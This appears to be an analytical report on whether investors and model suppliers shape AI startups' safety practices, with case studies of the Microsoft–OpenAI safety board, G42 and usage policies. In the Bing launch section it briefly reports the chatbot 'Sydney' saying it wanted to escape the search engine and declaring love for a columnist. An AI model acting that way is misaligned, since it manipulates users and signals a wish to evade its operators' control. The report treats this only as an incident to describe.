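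Small changes in safety effort also reduce the startup's own payoff very little. That payoff is 4 at *s* = 2 and 3.84 at *s* = 2.4, a loss of 4 per cent, but moving to *s* = 3 reduces it by a quarter. A minority investor might therefore get another week of testing just by asking, but would need much more leverage to have a product withdrawn. Similarly, an investor who wants less safety effort can get testing cut slightly without much resistance.

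An investment can change a startup's safety effort even when the investor's influence is zero. If the investment makes testing easier, lowering the startup's cost of safety from *s*² to 0.8*s*², the startup chooses *s* = 2.5. A large cloud commitment, such as Anthropic's, may have the opposite effect because it makes delay more expensive. If such a commitment raised the cost of safety to 1.25*s*², the startup would choose 1.6 without anyone asking it to hurry, the same level as under the sales-minded investor in the table.

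All of these numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *L*, *r* or *g* for an AI startup. The model also treats safety as one quantity, but an investor worried about its reputation will care most about the parts that outsiders can see. It might well push for a published policy and let the startup skip the two-week check. Harm to patients affects the result only when it also hurts the startup or the investor, so *s* = 2 is the level the startup would choose and may not be enough to protect patients. Finally, the model holds *L* fixed, although real founders have some say in who invests and on what terms.

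### How much influence startups give away

Founders do seem to use their say in who invests. *Swimming with Sharks* (Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, 2008) examines when startups take money from operating companies, which might copy their technology, rather than only from safer investors such as venture capital firms. It covers 701 American technology startups and their 4,077 funding rounds between 1979 and 2003. About one round in five included a corporate investor.

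The need for cash mattered most in whether a startup took a corporate investor. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical spread in the data) in the size of the round raised the probability that it had one by 10 per cent. The same rise in the need for manufacturing capacity raised it by 4 per cent. Startups were also more likely to accept a corporate investor when they could protect themselves by waiting for a later round (4 per cent) or by working in an industry where trade secrets are effective (2 per cent), but patents made no significant difference.

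In the case of safety, both defences reduce *L*. A startup that waits until its third round already has a product and settled habits, and one that relies on secrecy will be reluctant to share detailed test results. A venture capital firm also invested in 84 per cent of the rounds with a corporate investor, so a corporation that wanted more testing might have had to persuade a co-investor that wanted growth.

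Katila and colleagues also interviewed corporate investors, who often preferred not to have a board seat because a director owes a duty to the startup, and a corporation without a director on the board can pursue its own interests more freely. Besides merger law, this could also explain the missing board seats at AI companies. If so, it is discouraging, because it means the investors stayed off the boards to put their own interests first.

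These findings apply to AI startups only if they have a real choice of investors. The startups in the sample had already attracted professional investors, and most could probably have found others. A company that makes software for lawyers may be in that position today, but one that needs billions of dollars of computing to train a model has few potential investors and cannot wait for a later funding round.

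### What passes between startups with the same investor

An investor with several startups in one field learns how each one works and can pass on what it learns. In *Exposed*, Pahnke, McDonald and colleagues (2015) examined all 147 venture-backed American startups that developed devices for minimally invasive surgery between 1986 and 2007. They counted the products from each company that the Food and Drug Administration, the US medical regulator, authorised each year. Companies that shared one investor with a competitor introduced 30 per cent fewer products than companies that shared none, after adjusting for age, funding, location and other differences.

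The loss fell mainly on startups that the investor seemed to favour less. Sharing an investor with a competitor was associated with 55 per cent fewer products if the investor had backed the competitor through more rounds, but with almost no loss if it had backed the startup through more rounds. For startups that were closer than their competitors to the investor's office, it was associated with 21 per cent more products.

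Pahnke and colleagues inferred leaks from the pattern of approvals and from interviews, but never observed one directly. One industry expert they interviewed said the leaks concerned product design and regulatory information. A stricter comparison of matched startups before and after they acquired such a tie found an effect in the same direction, but it was only marginally significant. The number of approved products also does not measure how safe they are.

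Much regulatory information is about safety. An investor who has watched one startup prove to the regulator that its device works can show the next startup how to do so. This hurts the company that worked out the method but may help patients. In AI, an investor could also spread a good test for invented drugs across its whole portfolio. But founders who expect leaks say less, and they would be especially reluctant to describe a test that their product had failed.

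The result would apply to AI only if two conditions held. First, safety information would need commercial value, as it had for surgical devices, which companies could not sell without approval. Most AI products need no such approval, so competitors have less reason to want safety information. Second, the investor would need stakes in competing startups. The OpenAI Startup Fund's portfolio is broad enough for some of its startups to compete with each other, but the larger worry is probably that a developer itself sells products that compete with the startup's. The venture firms in the study made no surgical devices, so founders had one less reason to distrust them.

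### What full owners did about injuries

Better evidence that an owner can change safety practice comes from private equity buyouts, in which an investment firm buys a whole company, usually with a lot of borrowed money. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) matched 244 buyouts of publicly traded US companies to injury records from 13,452 of those companies' workplaces. It compared the four years before each buyout with the four years after, using workplaces of similar size in the same industry as a control group.

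Annual injuries fell by 0.74 to 1.00 per hundred employees, or 11.1 to 15.0 per cent of the earlier average. The fall began in the second year and lasted at least until the fourth. Government inspectors who arrived unannounced also found fewer violations, which suggests that companies were not just hiding injuries from the new owners.

It is less clear how the owners reduced injuries. The fall in injuries was no larger where they had replaced the chair or put their own people on the board, and it was smaller where they had replaced the chief executive. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that monitoring became closer and managers collected more information at every level, sometimes including injury figures. If they are right, a monthly report may improve safety more than a seat on the board, and an investor with a small stake can ask for one.

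The comparison with AI startups is weak in other respects. A buyout firm owns the company and can dismiss its managers, which puts *L* close to 1. If the effect shrank in proportion to ownership, an investor with a tenth of the shares would reduce injuries by 1.1 to 1.5 per cent, too little to notice. Injuries also cost the employer money and are easy to count, because US law requires employers to log them. No comparable log exists for a chatbot's bad advice, and the harm usually falls on the person who follows it.

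In an earlier draft of their study, Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw (2018) reported that injuries fell after buyouts of listed companies but not after buyouts of companies that were already private. They linked the improvement to relief from stock-market pressure for quick profits, though the later version treats this explanation as speculative. If it is correct, a new investor would not bring the same relief to a startup, which is already private, and may instead press it to grow quickly.

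Some buyouts also have bad safety outcomes despite the average fall in injuries. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project (2022), a campaign group, reported that US safety officials had investigated at least four amputations and three deaths at Packers Sanitation after the private equity firm Blackstone bought it in 2018. One company doesn't disprove an average across 244 buyouts. But injuries fell less where buyouts had left more debt, so the financing terms seem to matter as well as the owner's intentions.

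### Customers have more pull than suppliers

Large companies also influence businesses in which they hold no stake. Dai, Liang and Ng (2021), in *Socially responsible corporate customers*, asked whether companies that behave well make their suppliers behave better. Their 2019 working paper covers 34,117 customer-supplier pairs in 50 countries from 2003 to 2015, and measures behaviour by commercial ratings of social and environmental conduct. A rise of one standard deviation in a customer's rating was followed by an improvement of about 8 per cent among its direct suppliers, taken together. Suppliers had no such effect on their customers.

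Responsible customers may choose suppliers that are already responsible, so Dai and colleagues also looked at close shareholder votes on proposals to improve a company's conduct. Whether a proposal narrowly passes or narrowly fails is close to chance. Suppliers of companies where the proposal had narrowly passed scored higher the next year than suppliers of companies where it had narrowly failed. The gap was modest, at 24 per cent of a standard deviation, but it is fairly convincing evidence that customers influence their suppliers.

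This influence runs from buyers to suppliers, but a large AI developer that invests in an app company is usually its supplier, selling it a model and computing. The evidence from other industries therefore suggests that the startup should expect more pressure from the hospitals and banks that buy its product. The result fits Amazon's relationship with Anthropic better, because Amazon resells Claude to its cloud customers and so is partly a buyer. It would fit app startups only if power comes from being hard to replace rather than from being the paying customer. That is plausible for the supplier of a leading model, but the study did not test it.

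Dai and colleagues also found that customers had less influence over highly innovative suppliers, and most AI startups are highly innovative. But customers had more influence when the two companies shared an investor or a director, which suggests that ownership can strengthen a commercial tie. The ratings are also an imperfect measure, because a company can often improve its score by publishing a policy.

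### Pressure, imitation and training

Organisations can also grow alike without anyone intending it. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell, 2000, first published in 1983) describes three ways this happens. An organisation may conform to pressure from others it depends on (coercive). It may copy others, typically because it is unsure what to do (mimetic). Or its staff may belong to a profession whose members bring the same training and standards to every employer (normative).

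*Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, from Stanford Graduate School of Business, discusses the case of WNET, a public television station in New York. The station relied on government money, and after the Reagan administration cut that money, it felt pressure to conform to avoid upsetting its critics in Washington. Meanwhile, consultants were working with the station, and people across the industry changed jobs and took their habits with them.

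An AI startup could adopt a safety norm in three ways. An investor could make the norm a condition of investment, which is coercive pressure. A founder who doesn't know what a usage policy should contain will probably copy one from a well-known developer. An engineer who leaves that developer to join the startup brings professional standards for what to test before release. The last two don't require investment, so a resemblance between funded startups and their investors is, by itself, weak evidence that the investment caused it.

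Copying also spreads bad practices as readily as good ones. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation*, a study of how organisations copy one another, found that uncertainty increased the copying of common practices and, to some extent, of organisations with particular traits, such as size. It did not increase the copying of practices that had worked. Nobody is very sure which AI safety tests work, so startups may well converge on whatever the largest developers do. They can also copy only what they can see, and a policy on a website is much easier to see than a check that delays a release.

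The closest evidence on AI startups comes from a survey by Bessen and colleagues in early 2021, which received 225 responses, a response rate of 6 per cent. Among comparable startups, those that shared data with a large technology firm were 23 percentage points more likely to have written ethical principles for AI. They were also 23 points more likely to report turning down business because of such principles, and 15 points more likely to report dropping training data.

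Sharing data, however, need not involve any investment. Startups that had money from institutional investors (Series A or later) were 25 percentage points less likely to have principles. The paper's abstract gives the opposite impression, seemingly because it relies on a separate calculation for startups that had both this money and funding from before the end of 2019. Even those startups were less likely to have principles than startups with neither. Few startups in the sample had institutional money, so the negative result is uncertain too. Bessen and colleagues made no claim about cause and noted that technology firms may prefer to share data with startups that already have principles. The principles mostly concerned bias and privacy, so a startup could follow them without testing whether its product gives dangerous advice.

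In *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development*, Impink (2024) found the same link between data sharing and written principles in a larger sample of 376 startups. Nearly half of the startups shared data with a technology firm, but only 15 per cent did so with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so most of these ties were with smaller firms than the investors at issue here. Startups with a policy had not raised more funding than those without one, but startups that had acted on their principles, for example by dropping data or turning away customers, had raised more. Investors may be rewarding such actions, or startups that investors already like may find it easier to turn a customer away.

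## What happened when safety terms were written into a deal?

Deals with known safety arrangements provide more direct evidence about AI startups than studies of surgical devices or buyouts. Few such deals are public, and Microsoft was the investor in the two best-documented ones. It ran a joint safety board with OpenAI, and it invested in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, under an agreement the companies worked out in consultation with two governments.

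### An early promise and a veto

OpenAI's charter, a 2018 statement of principles, promises that if another developer comes close to safely building artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work), OpenAI will stop competing and help that developer. Staff called this promise "merge and assist". Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI and now Anthropic's chief executive, made it his main safety demand when Microsoft first invested in 2019. As the deal closed, he found out that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to notes of his that Tech Brew described.

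Amodei now runs a competitor of OpenAI, and his notes give only one side's account. But the veto is easy to believe, because an investor would hardly want OpenAI to give its work to a rival. Anyone who read only the public charter would have thought the promise much firmer than it was, because the veto was in a private contract.

### How the Deployment Safety Board worked

Microsoft and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. Microsoft described the board in *Microsoft's AI Safety Policies*, a paper it prepared for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one was supposed to go to the board for review before its first release or its deployment in a product.

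For each review, staff documented in detail how they had looked for, measured and tried to reduce risks. The documents could cover adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders "as appropriate". The board also considered what the model could do, since developers often don't know this in advance. Microsoft then ran its own review of the finished product. By October 2023, the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

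As described, this is stronger than the consultation rights in the FTC's report, because the review came before release and did not depend on somebody first becoming worried. But Microsoft's account of the board leaves out the thresholds, the members' names and how they settled disagreements. It also does not mention any contract that required a review, or any penalty for skipping one.

Outsiders had trouble working out even the basic facts. The forum post *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership* complained that neither company had explained how much access Microsoft had to OpenAI's models, and inferred that Bing Chat, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, did not run on the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had already refined with human feedback. If so, tests of OpenAI's version would have been a poor guide to how Microsoft's behaved, and a review before each deployment would have mattered more than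 a review before the first release.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then unreleased, on Bing users in India without their knowledge. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker in April 2026 that the test had bypassed the joint safety board. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarised their findings. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, heard about it informally after a directors' meeting in which Sam Altman had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, said the incident was "kind of completely ignored".

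A book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey gives a similar account. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from the book, Altman did not tell the directors that Microsoft had run the test without approval. In winter 2022 he also told them that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that the committee had approved only one.

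If Toner was right, the committee was more than a rubber stamp, since two of the three changes did not have its approval. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to make the chief executive obey the committee, but if they heard about its decisions only from him, they might not learn of a refusal and so could not act on it.

Microsoft's account changed. In 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, later told the New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. According to Madhyamam, Microsoft then confirmed that they had. The 2023 statement could still be accurate, because the test might have begun with older models in 2020 and switched to GPT-4 two years later.

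Microsoft's use of GPT-4 in India is no longer disputed. The claim that the test lacked the board's approval comes from insiders at OpenAI. The book and the magazine agree on this, but they may have relied on some of the same people. It is less clear who at OpenAI knew at the time. According to Madhyamam's summary, OpenAI had advised against the test, but Microsoft did not disclose it to OpenAI's leaders. Both can be true if OpenAI's staff objected to a proposal and nobody told the leaders that Microsoft had gone ahead.

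The 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI did little to settle whether OpenAI's safety practices were adequate. Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, and the jury also heard from a director who had voted to fire Altman. Piedmont Exedra reported that both suggested OpenAI was not properly fulfilling its mission. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that the jury rejected the suit because Musk had filed it too late, so it did not have to decide that question.

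None of these accounts mentions a penalty for Microsoft. In January 2023, soon after the test, the two companies announced a further multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. OpenAI was in a weak position to punish Microsoft because it relied on the company for money and nearly all its computing. The most obvious sanction, withholding the next model, would have endangered both. The startup would have had to restrain its investor, the reverse of the usual picture of a careful investor restraining a hasty startup.

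### The Bing launch

The test in India could still have been useful, because it exposed problems while few people were using the chatbot. Users there were complaining about its behaviour in November 2022, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. Microsoft launched the new Bing more widely in February 2023. In one long conversation, which the New York Times put on its front page, the chatbot called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for a columnist. Fortune (2023) also reported that users in India had encountered the bad behaviour months earlier.

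OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of launching a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023). OpenAI also gave Microsoft only a few weeks' notice before it opened ChatGPT to the public, and some Microsoft employees worried that ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing. OpenAI may have been more careful than Microsoft about Bing, but it probably made Microsoft more impatient by releasing a competing chatbot at short notice.

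Microsoft gave a more favourable account of the launch in its 2023 paper. It said its staff had tested the model extensively with OpenAI, run many rounds of tests on the chatbot itself, and released it first as a limited preview so that they could fix problems before more people used it. The paper also lists a cap on conversation length among Microsoft's steps to manage risk, but Windows Central's report shows that Microsoft imposed a five-turn limit only after long conversations had gone wrong in public.

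Previews normally reveal new problems, but users in India had apparently already found some of the ones in this preview. Either their complaints did not reach the people preparing the launch, or those people knew and launched anyway. Microsoft's account of the launch does not mention the Indian test. A competitor's product was attracting millions of users, which made a safety norm hard to keep, and the joint review did not delay the launch long enough to fix the problem.

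### Safety wording in the later agreements

Microsoft wrote in 2023 that it expected the joint board's process to evolve. It did not mention the board when it announced two later agreements with OpenAI, in October 2025 and April 2026. The board may still be operating, or the companies may have let it lapse.

The October 2025 agreement accompanied OpenAI's conversion of its business into a public benefit corporation. In *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership*, Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of about 27 per cent at roughly $135 billion and announced that OpenAI would buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. The announcement refers directly to safety only once, where it states that Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models would run until 2032 and would cover models developed after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". It does not specify the guardrails or who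 decides whether they are appropriate.

A more precise term required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI. If the panel agreed, Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. So the two companies had agreed to let outsiders make a technical judgement worth billions of dollars. The panel would judge how capable a model was, so a dangerous model could still pass, but the companies could in principle have given outsiders a similar role in safety testing.

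The agreement also limited the computing power Microsoft could use for its models if it used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before anyone had declared that AGI had been reached. Such a limit could slow a dangerous race. However, Microsoft described the limits as much larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, so they would not have constrained it for a while. The companies may have wanted them for commercial reasons.

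In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI jointly announced that the October terms still applied (Microsoft, 2026), but two months later they replaced several of them. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments continue until 2030 regardless of its "technology progress", and Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive (Microsoft, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*). Willison (2026) compared the wording of the successive announcements and concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied, and The Decoder reported the same.

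Microsoft's April announcement contains no safety wording, although the full contract may. The revised AGI clause had been in force for six months. Two companies can change a contract between themselves if both want to, and the public has no say in the amendment. A safety term that protects the public is therefore vulnerable whenever both companies would make more money without it.

### Microsoft's agreement with G42

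In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. G42 runs data centres and built Jais, a leading Arabic language model. It agreed to move its main technology onto Microsoft's cloud, and the companies promised to support a $1 billion fund for developers in the region. Microsoft called the arrangement behind the deal a "first-of-its-kind binding agreement" on the secure and responsible development of AI.

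The agreement, formally called the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, is between Microsoft and G42, which developed it in close consultation with the governments of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The announcement describes its terms in a few lines. The companies will apply "world-class best practices", strengthen the security of the infrastructure they share, and comply with American and international laws on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. The promise to obey the law adds little by itself, except that it may let Microsoft act on a breach that a regulator has missed or cannot punish.

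The American government had clear reasons to take an interest in the deal. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser. *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2024) reports that the company had faced accusations of links to a spying app and claims that it might have collected Americans' genetic data for China. The agreement was probably meant above all to keep American technology away from China. That is a kind of safety aim, but G42 could comply fully and still sell a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice.

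Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board as part of the deal. He was well suited to oversee safety there because he also co-chaired Microsoft's responsible AI council. He could ask G42's managers what they had tested and would recognise a poor answer. But he represents a minority shareholder, and the board's chairman is one of the most powerful officials in the UAE.

Microsoft's announcement does not describe how anyone will check G42's compliance or what the penalty for a breach would be. In practice Microsoft has strong leverage over G42, because it could suspend the cloud services on which G42's products will run. Microsoft would lose money by doing so, since G42 is now a large customer as well as an investment. The American government also has leverage, because in October 2023 it extended its licensing rules for advanced AI chips to the UAE. G42 therefore needs its approval,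 directly or through a supplier, to obtain the best hardware. The UAE's government is a less credible enforcer, because its security adviser chairs G42.

Some evidence suggests that G42 changed its behaviour, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the change to Microsoft's investment. In December 2023, four months before Microsoft announced the deal, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company could not "work with both sides" and would cut its ties with Chinese hardware suppliers. G42 may have made the change to win the investment, to satisfy American officials or to keep its access to chips.

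G42 also published a frontier safety framework in February 2025, describing the dangerous abilities it would test for and how it would respond to them. In May 2024, it had signed voluntary commitments at an AI summit in Seoul, promising to publish a framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. Amazon and Meta signed the same commitments and published their frameworks that same month, though Microsoft has no comparable stake in either company. The Seoul commitments therefore explain G42's framework better than Microsoft's investment does. Microsoft may still have influenced what G42 wrote or encouraged it to sign the commitments. G42's break with its Chinese suppliers began before both the deal and the Seoul summit, and the chip rules explain it better than either does.

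### When someone outside the deal can enforce the terms

California and Delaware imposed a different kind of safety term on OpenAI. The company needed both states' attorneys general not to object to its 2025 conversion, and both asked for commitments in return. Delaware's conditions included that OpenAI's nonprofit parent keeps the sole power to appoint the new company's directors and can remove them (Delaware News, 2025). On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests.

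That last condition deals with the problem the India test exposed. When directors decide whether a model is safe to release, they must ignore the profits of stockholders, including Microsoft, which owns more than a quarter of the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had criticised the conversion, counted 20 concessions in the two states' agreements and called this the most important. Anthropic tried to protect itself in a similar way when Amazon first invested in 2023. It announced that its governance would not change and that the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep guiding the company under its own policy on testing models.

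Directors can obey the rule in form but not in spirit, because someone who wants to release a model early for the sake of the share price can always argue that doing so serves the mission. But an attorney general can ask for the reasons, and anyone can read the terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The Sacramento Bee reported that after Musk's suit failed, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked California to investigate possible conflicts of interest in an OpenAI contract and to confirm that the company's structure still provided enough oversight.

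California sued OpenAI in November 2026, seeking a court order to make it test and develop its models safely, according to Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026). The suit alleges consumer safety violations, which a state might pursue even without such a memorandum, so it is weak evidence that the 2025 conditions made a difference.

| Arrangement | Who could enforce it | Cost of a breach | What the public can see |
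|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Deployment Safety Board | Microsoft and OpenAI | None reported after the India test | Microsoft's short description |
| Microsoft–G42 agreement | Microsoft, and the US government through chip licences | Not announced, but G42 could lose cloud services or chips | A few lines in an announcement |
| State conditions on OpenAI | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | Possible legal action | The memorandum and Delaware's statement |

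The joint board is the worst of these arrangements because one of the two parties enforcing the rule also broke it, and the other depended on the party that broke it. G42 has more to lose, and at least one of its enforcers has little financial interest in its growth. The states' conditions have the most independent enforcers, but those conditions are not investment terms. The states could demand them only because a nonprofit needed permission to restructure, and most startups never need that kind of permission.

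Amazon could set safety tests for its cloud marketplace without owning any shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft has done something similar. In August 2025, Microsoft was preparing to offer Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, on its cloud. Çıtak (2025), in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, relayed a report that Microsoft's testers had "ugly" safety findings. Microsoft opened the model only to selected customers. Yet earlier that year it had rushed a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek onto its cloud, on the orders of its chief executive, Satya Nadella. The speed of a distributor's checks can evidently depend on how much it wants the product.

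### What a clause in an ordinary funding round could do

Small startups don't have joint safety boards or agreements drafted with governments, so an investor who wants a safety term has to fit it into the usual contracts of a funding round. These begin with a term sheet, a short and mostly non-binding summary of what the two sides intend. A safety promise that appears only in the term sheet may have no legal force once the investment is made.

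A safety term can go in several places in the full contracts. In a representation, the startup states a fact at signing, for example that it has tested every version of its software now in use. Under a closing condition, the investor holds back the investment until the startup has done something. In a covenant, the startup promises to do something in the future, such as send the investor a summary of the safety tests before each release. An investor can also put any of these in a side letter, a separate agreement that the other investors may never see.

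A covenant fits safety best, because a startup's riskiest product is often one it has not yet built, but it is difficult to enforce. When one party breaks a contract, courts generally compensate the other for what it lost. Suppose the imaginary startup that drafts doctors' notes skips its two-week check, and its software then puts the wrong drug in a patient's record. The patient suffers most of the harm but is not a party to the contract. The investor may have no provable loss, and if the early release won a large customer, the investor's shares are worth more.

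An investor that holds back half of its money until the startup has run its safety check doesn't have to prove a loss if the startup skips the check. But the founder may decide to give up that half if it is $2 million and skipping the check would win a hospital contract that earns the startup $3 million. Once the investor has paid in full, it has nothing left to withhold, so this method works for one or two releases rather than for the life of the company. The contract could also let the investor sell its shares back to the startup after a serious breach, but a young company seldom has the cash to buy them.

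The investor must also want to use the remedy. If the hospital contract raises the startup's value by $20 million and the investor owns a tenth of the company, the investor gains $2 million when the startup skips the check. The investor can also waive the clause. Microsoft had a larger incentive of this kind with Bing, and it has another with G42, whose growth brings in cloud revenue.

The contract could take the decision away from the investor by having a neutral agent hold the money and pay it out only after an independent evaluator confirmed that the startup had done the check. The investor and the founder could still agree to cancel the arrangement, as Microsoft and OpenAI did with their AGI clause, unless the contract also gave a third party the right to object. The hospitals would be a natural choice because their patients bear the risk. They could require the check in their own purchase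 contracts, but they cannot rely on a promise in a side letter they have never seen.

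## Do usage policies follow the investment or the use of the model?

An AI model supplier's usage policy binds a startup because the startup is a customer, whoever owns its shares. Startups that build on OpenAI's models therefore accept the same standard rules whether or not OpenAI has funded them. Those rules don't apply to a startup in the OpenAI Startup Fund that builds only on another company's model. The supplier also has a simpler remedy than an investor with a safety covenant, because it can cut off the startup's access to the model without first proving a loss.

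### From the provider's policy to the startup's users

Suppose the imaginary doctors'-notes startup builds on Claude. Its software sends text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which the startup can use only if it accepts Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. The current version dates from June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms. These terms incorporate Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, so a startup that breaks the policy also breaks its contract.

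The policy also covers "the end users of products or services integrating Claude", such as a doctor using a startup's product. The doctor has no contract with Anthropic, so Anthropic enforces the policy through the startup. If a user breaks the rules, Anthropic can suspend the startup's access. If someone sues Anthropic over what the user did, the startup must defend the case and pay any judgment.

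An older version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) required a startup only to make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that its users followed the usage policy. The current terms drop that phrase and apply the policy directly to "Customer and its Users". Anthropic could already suspend a startup for a user's breach and require it to cover the resulting claims, so the main change is that the startup can no longer argue that it made reasonable efforts.

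OpenAI's policies reach a startup's users in a similar way. Under OpenAI's standard customer agreement of May 2025, the startup promises that it "will not permit End Users to" break those policies, and it is responsible for whatever users do through its application. The startup can decide how to keep that promise, for example by writing its own usage policy, building a filter or simply waiting for complaints.

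OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) set stricter rules for a feature that creates synthetic voices. A startup that uses the feature must disclose that the speech comes from AI, must not deliberately remove OpenAI's markers of AI origin, and "must require End Users to comply" with the same rules. This last requirement is a flow-down term in the full sense, meaning that it makes a customer impose the provider's rules on its own users.

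Other rules reach users through product design. Anthropic requires consumer chatbots built on its models to tell people they are talking to an AI, at least at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. The notice need not mention Anthropic or Claude. People may therefore see the policy's effect every day without knowing its source, and a researcher could easily mistake a supplier's rule for an investor's influence.

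### Where the providers' rules differ

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all ban uses such as child sexual abuse material, terrorism, fraud and malicious hacking. Their rules for ordinary products differ more, as OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's policy and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) show.

| Issue | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google, for the Gemini API |
|---|---|---|---|
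| Products for under-18s | Allowed with a parent's consent and limits on content | Allowed under additional guidelines | Not allowed |
| Medical uses | Human review of automated high-stakes actions | Review by a qualified person, and disclosure to the patient, for advice on diagnosis or treatment | No use in clinical practice or to give medical advice |
| Using outputs to train a competing model | Banned unless an agreement permits it | Banned without approval | Banned |

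Google's API terms appear to rule out the doctors'-notes startup, since its customers would use the software "in clinical practice". Anthropic's requirements depend on what the software does. Internal drafting and summarising fall outside the strictest rules as long as the result is not itself medical advice. If the software began to recommend doses, a qualified person with the authority to change the recommendations would have to review each one. OpenAI requires customers to sign a healthcare addendum before they process protected patient data.

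These are real safety requirements, and a doctor who reads every recommendation will catch some mistakes. But none of the three providers requires the startup to run anything like its two-week check on past consultations. OpenAI and Anthropic make customers responsible for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose, and Google makes them responsible for choosing suitable safety settings. The standard terms do not require a startup to submit test results before releasing a product.

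OpenAI once came closer to requiring this. Its policy's changelog shows that developers had to submit their applications for review and, until October 2022, wait for approval. In November 2022 OpenAI stopped requiring them to register applications and relied on monitoring instead. The pre-release review had applied to ordinary customers, including those with no investment from OpenAI's fund, and OpenAI removed it for all of them.

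In November 2026, OpenAI again began requiring a few customers to get approval in advance. The requirement applies to companies that give others direct access to OpenAI's models, but not to those that only use a model to power their own application. Most startups of the kind that the OpenAI Startup Fund backs would therefore be unaffected.

A provider can change the rules for its customers much faster than an investor can renegotiate its deals. OpenAI published its latest policy on 21 October 2026, and it took effect 30 days later. Anthropic can also change its commercial terms on 30 days' notice. An investor that wanted a new safety covenant would normally need each startup to sign an amendment.

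A change to a usage policy can extend a safety rule to many companies at once. In an earlier policy update, Anthropic limited its requirements for high-risk uses to products whose output goes to consumers, and exempted dealings between businesses. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation about a person. A startup that sells dosing advice to hospitals could have relied on the old exemption, but now needs a qualified reviewer, whether or not it has an investor who cares about safety.

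### Monitoring, warning and suspension

Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use of its models, and automatic safeguards can block some outputs as the model produces them. If the company suspects a breach, it may warn the customer, slow, limit or suspend the customer's access, or end the contract. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer of a suspension, but accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

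Customers must also answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who they are and how they use the model. An ordinary API contract gives Anthropic this information right, which is more relevant to safety than the mostly commercial ones in the large partnerships.

OpenAI's agreement allows smaller steps before a full suspension. If a user with an account breaks the rules, OpenAI can ask the startup to suspend that user, and can do so itself if the startup is slow to act. It can also suspend the whole startup for breaking its policies. A startup that has committed to a minimum spend has more to lose, because any unpaid part falls due at once if OpenAI ends the contract over a breach. Customers who think OpenAI has made a mistake can appeal under its policy.

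Google keeps the prompts and responses of paying Gemini API customers for a limited time. It uses them only to detect and prevent breaches of its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and to make legally required disclosures. Applications with looser safety settings may need Google's approval.

This monitoring is better suited to catching misuse than carelessness. A request to the doctors'-notes software for instructions to make a nerve agent will probably stand out. But if the software adds a drug the doctor never prescribed, the sentence will look like thousands of others in medical notes. To find the error, the provider would have to compare each note with its consultation, which is what the startup's own check is supposed to do.

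It is also hard to learn how often providers enforce their rules. OpenAI's 2025 agreement bars each side from making public statements about their relationship without the other's written permission, and a startup that loses access may not want to announce it anyway. A shortage of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that OpenAI rarely enforces its rules, and the cases that do become public are likely to be those that journalists or campaigners had already noticed.

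Anthropic can suspend customers for reasons other than safety, too. It forbids them to use its services to build a competing product, and it can suspend them for doing so under the same clause that covers misuse. It can also end any customer's contract without cause on 30 days' notice. Anthropic could therefore cut off a startup that agreed to be bought by one of its competitors, even if every user had followed the usage policy.

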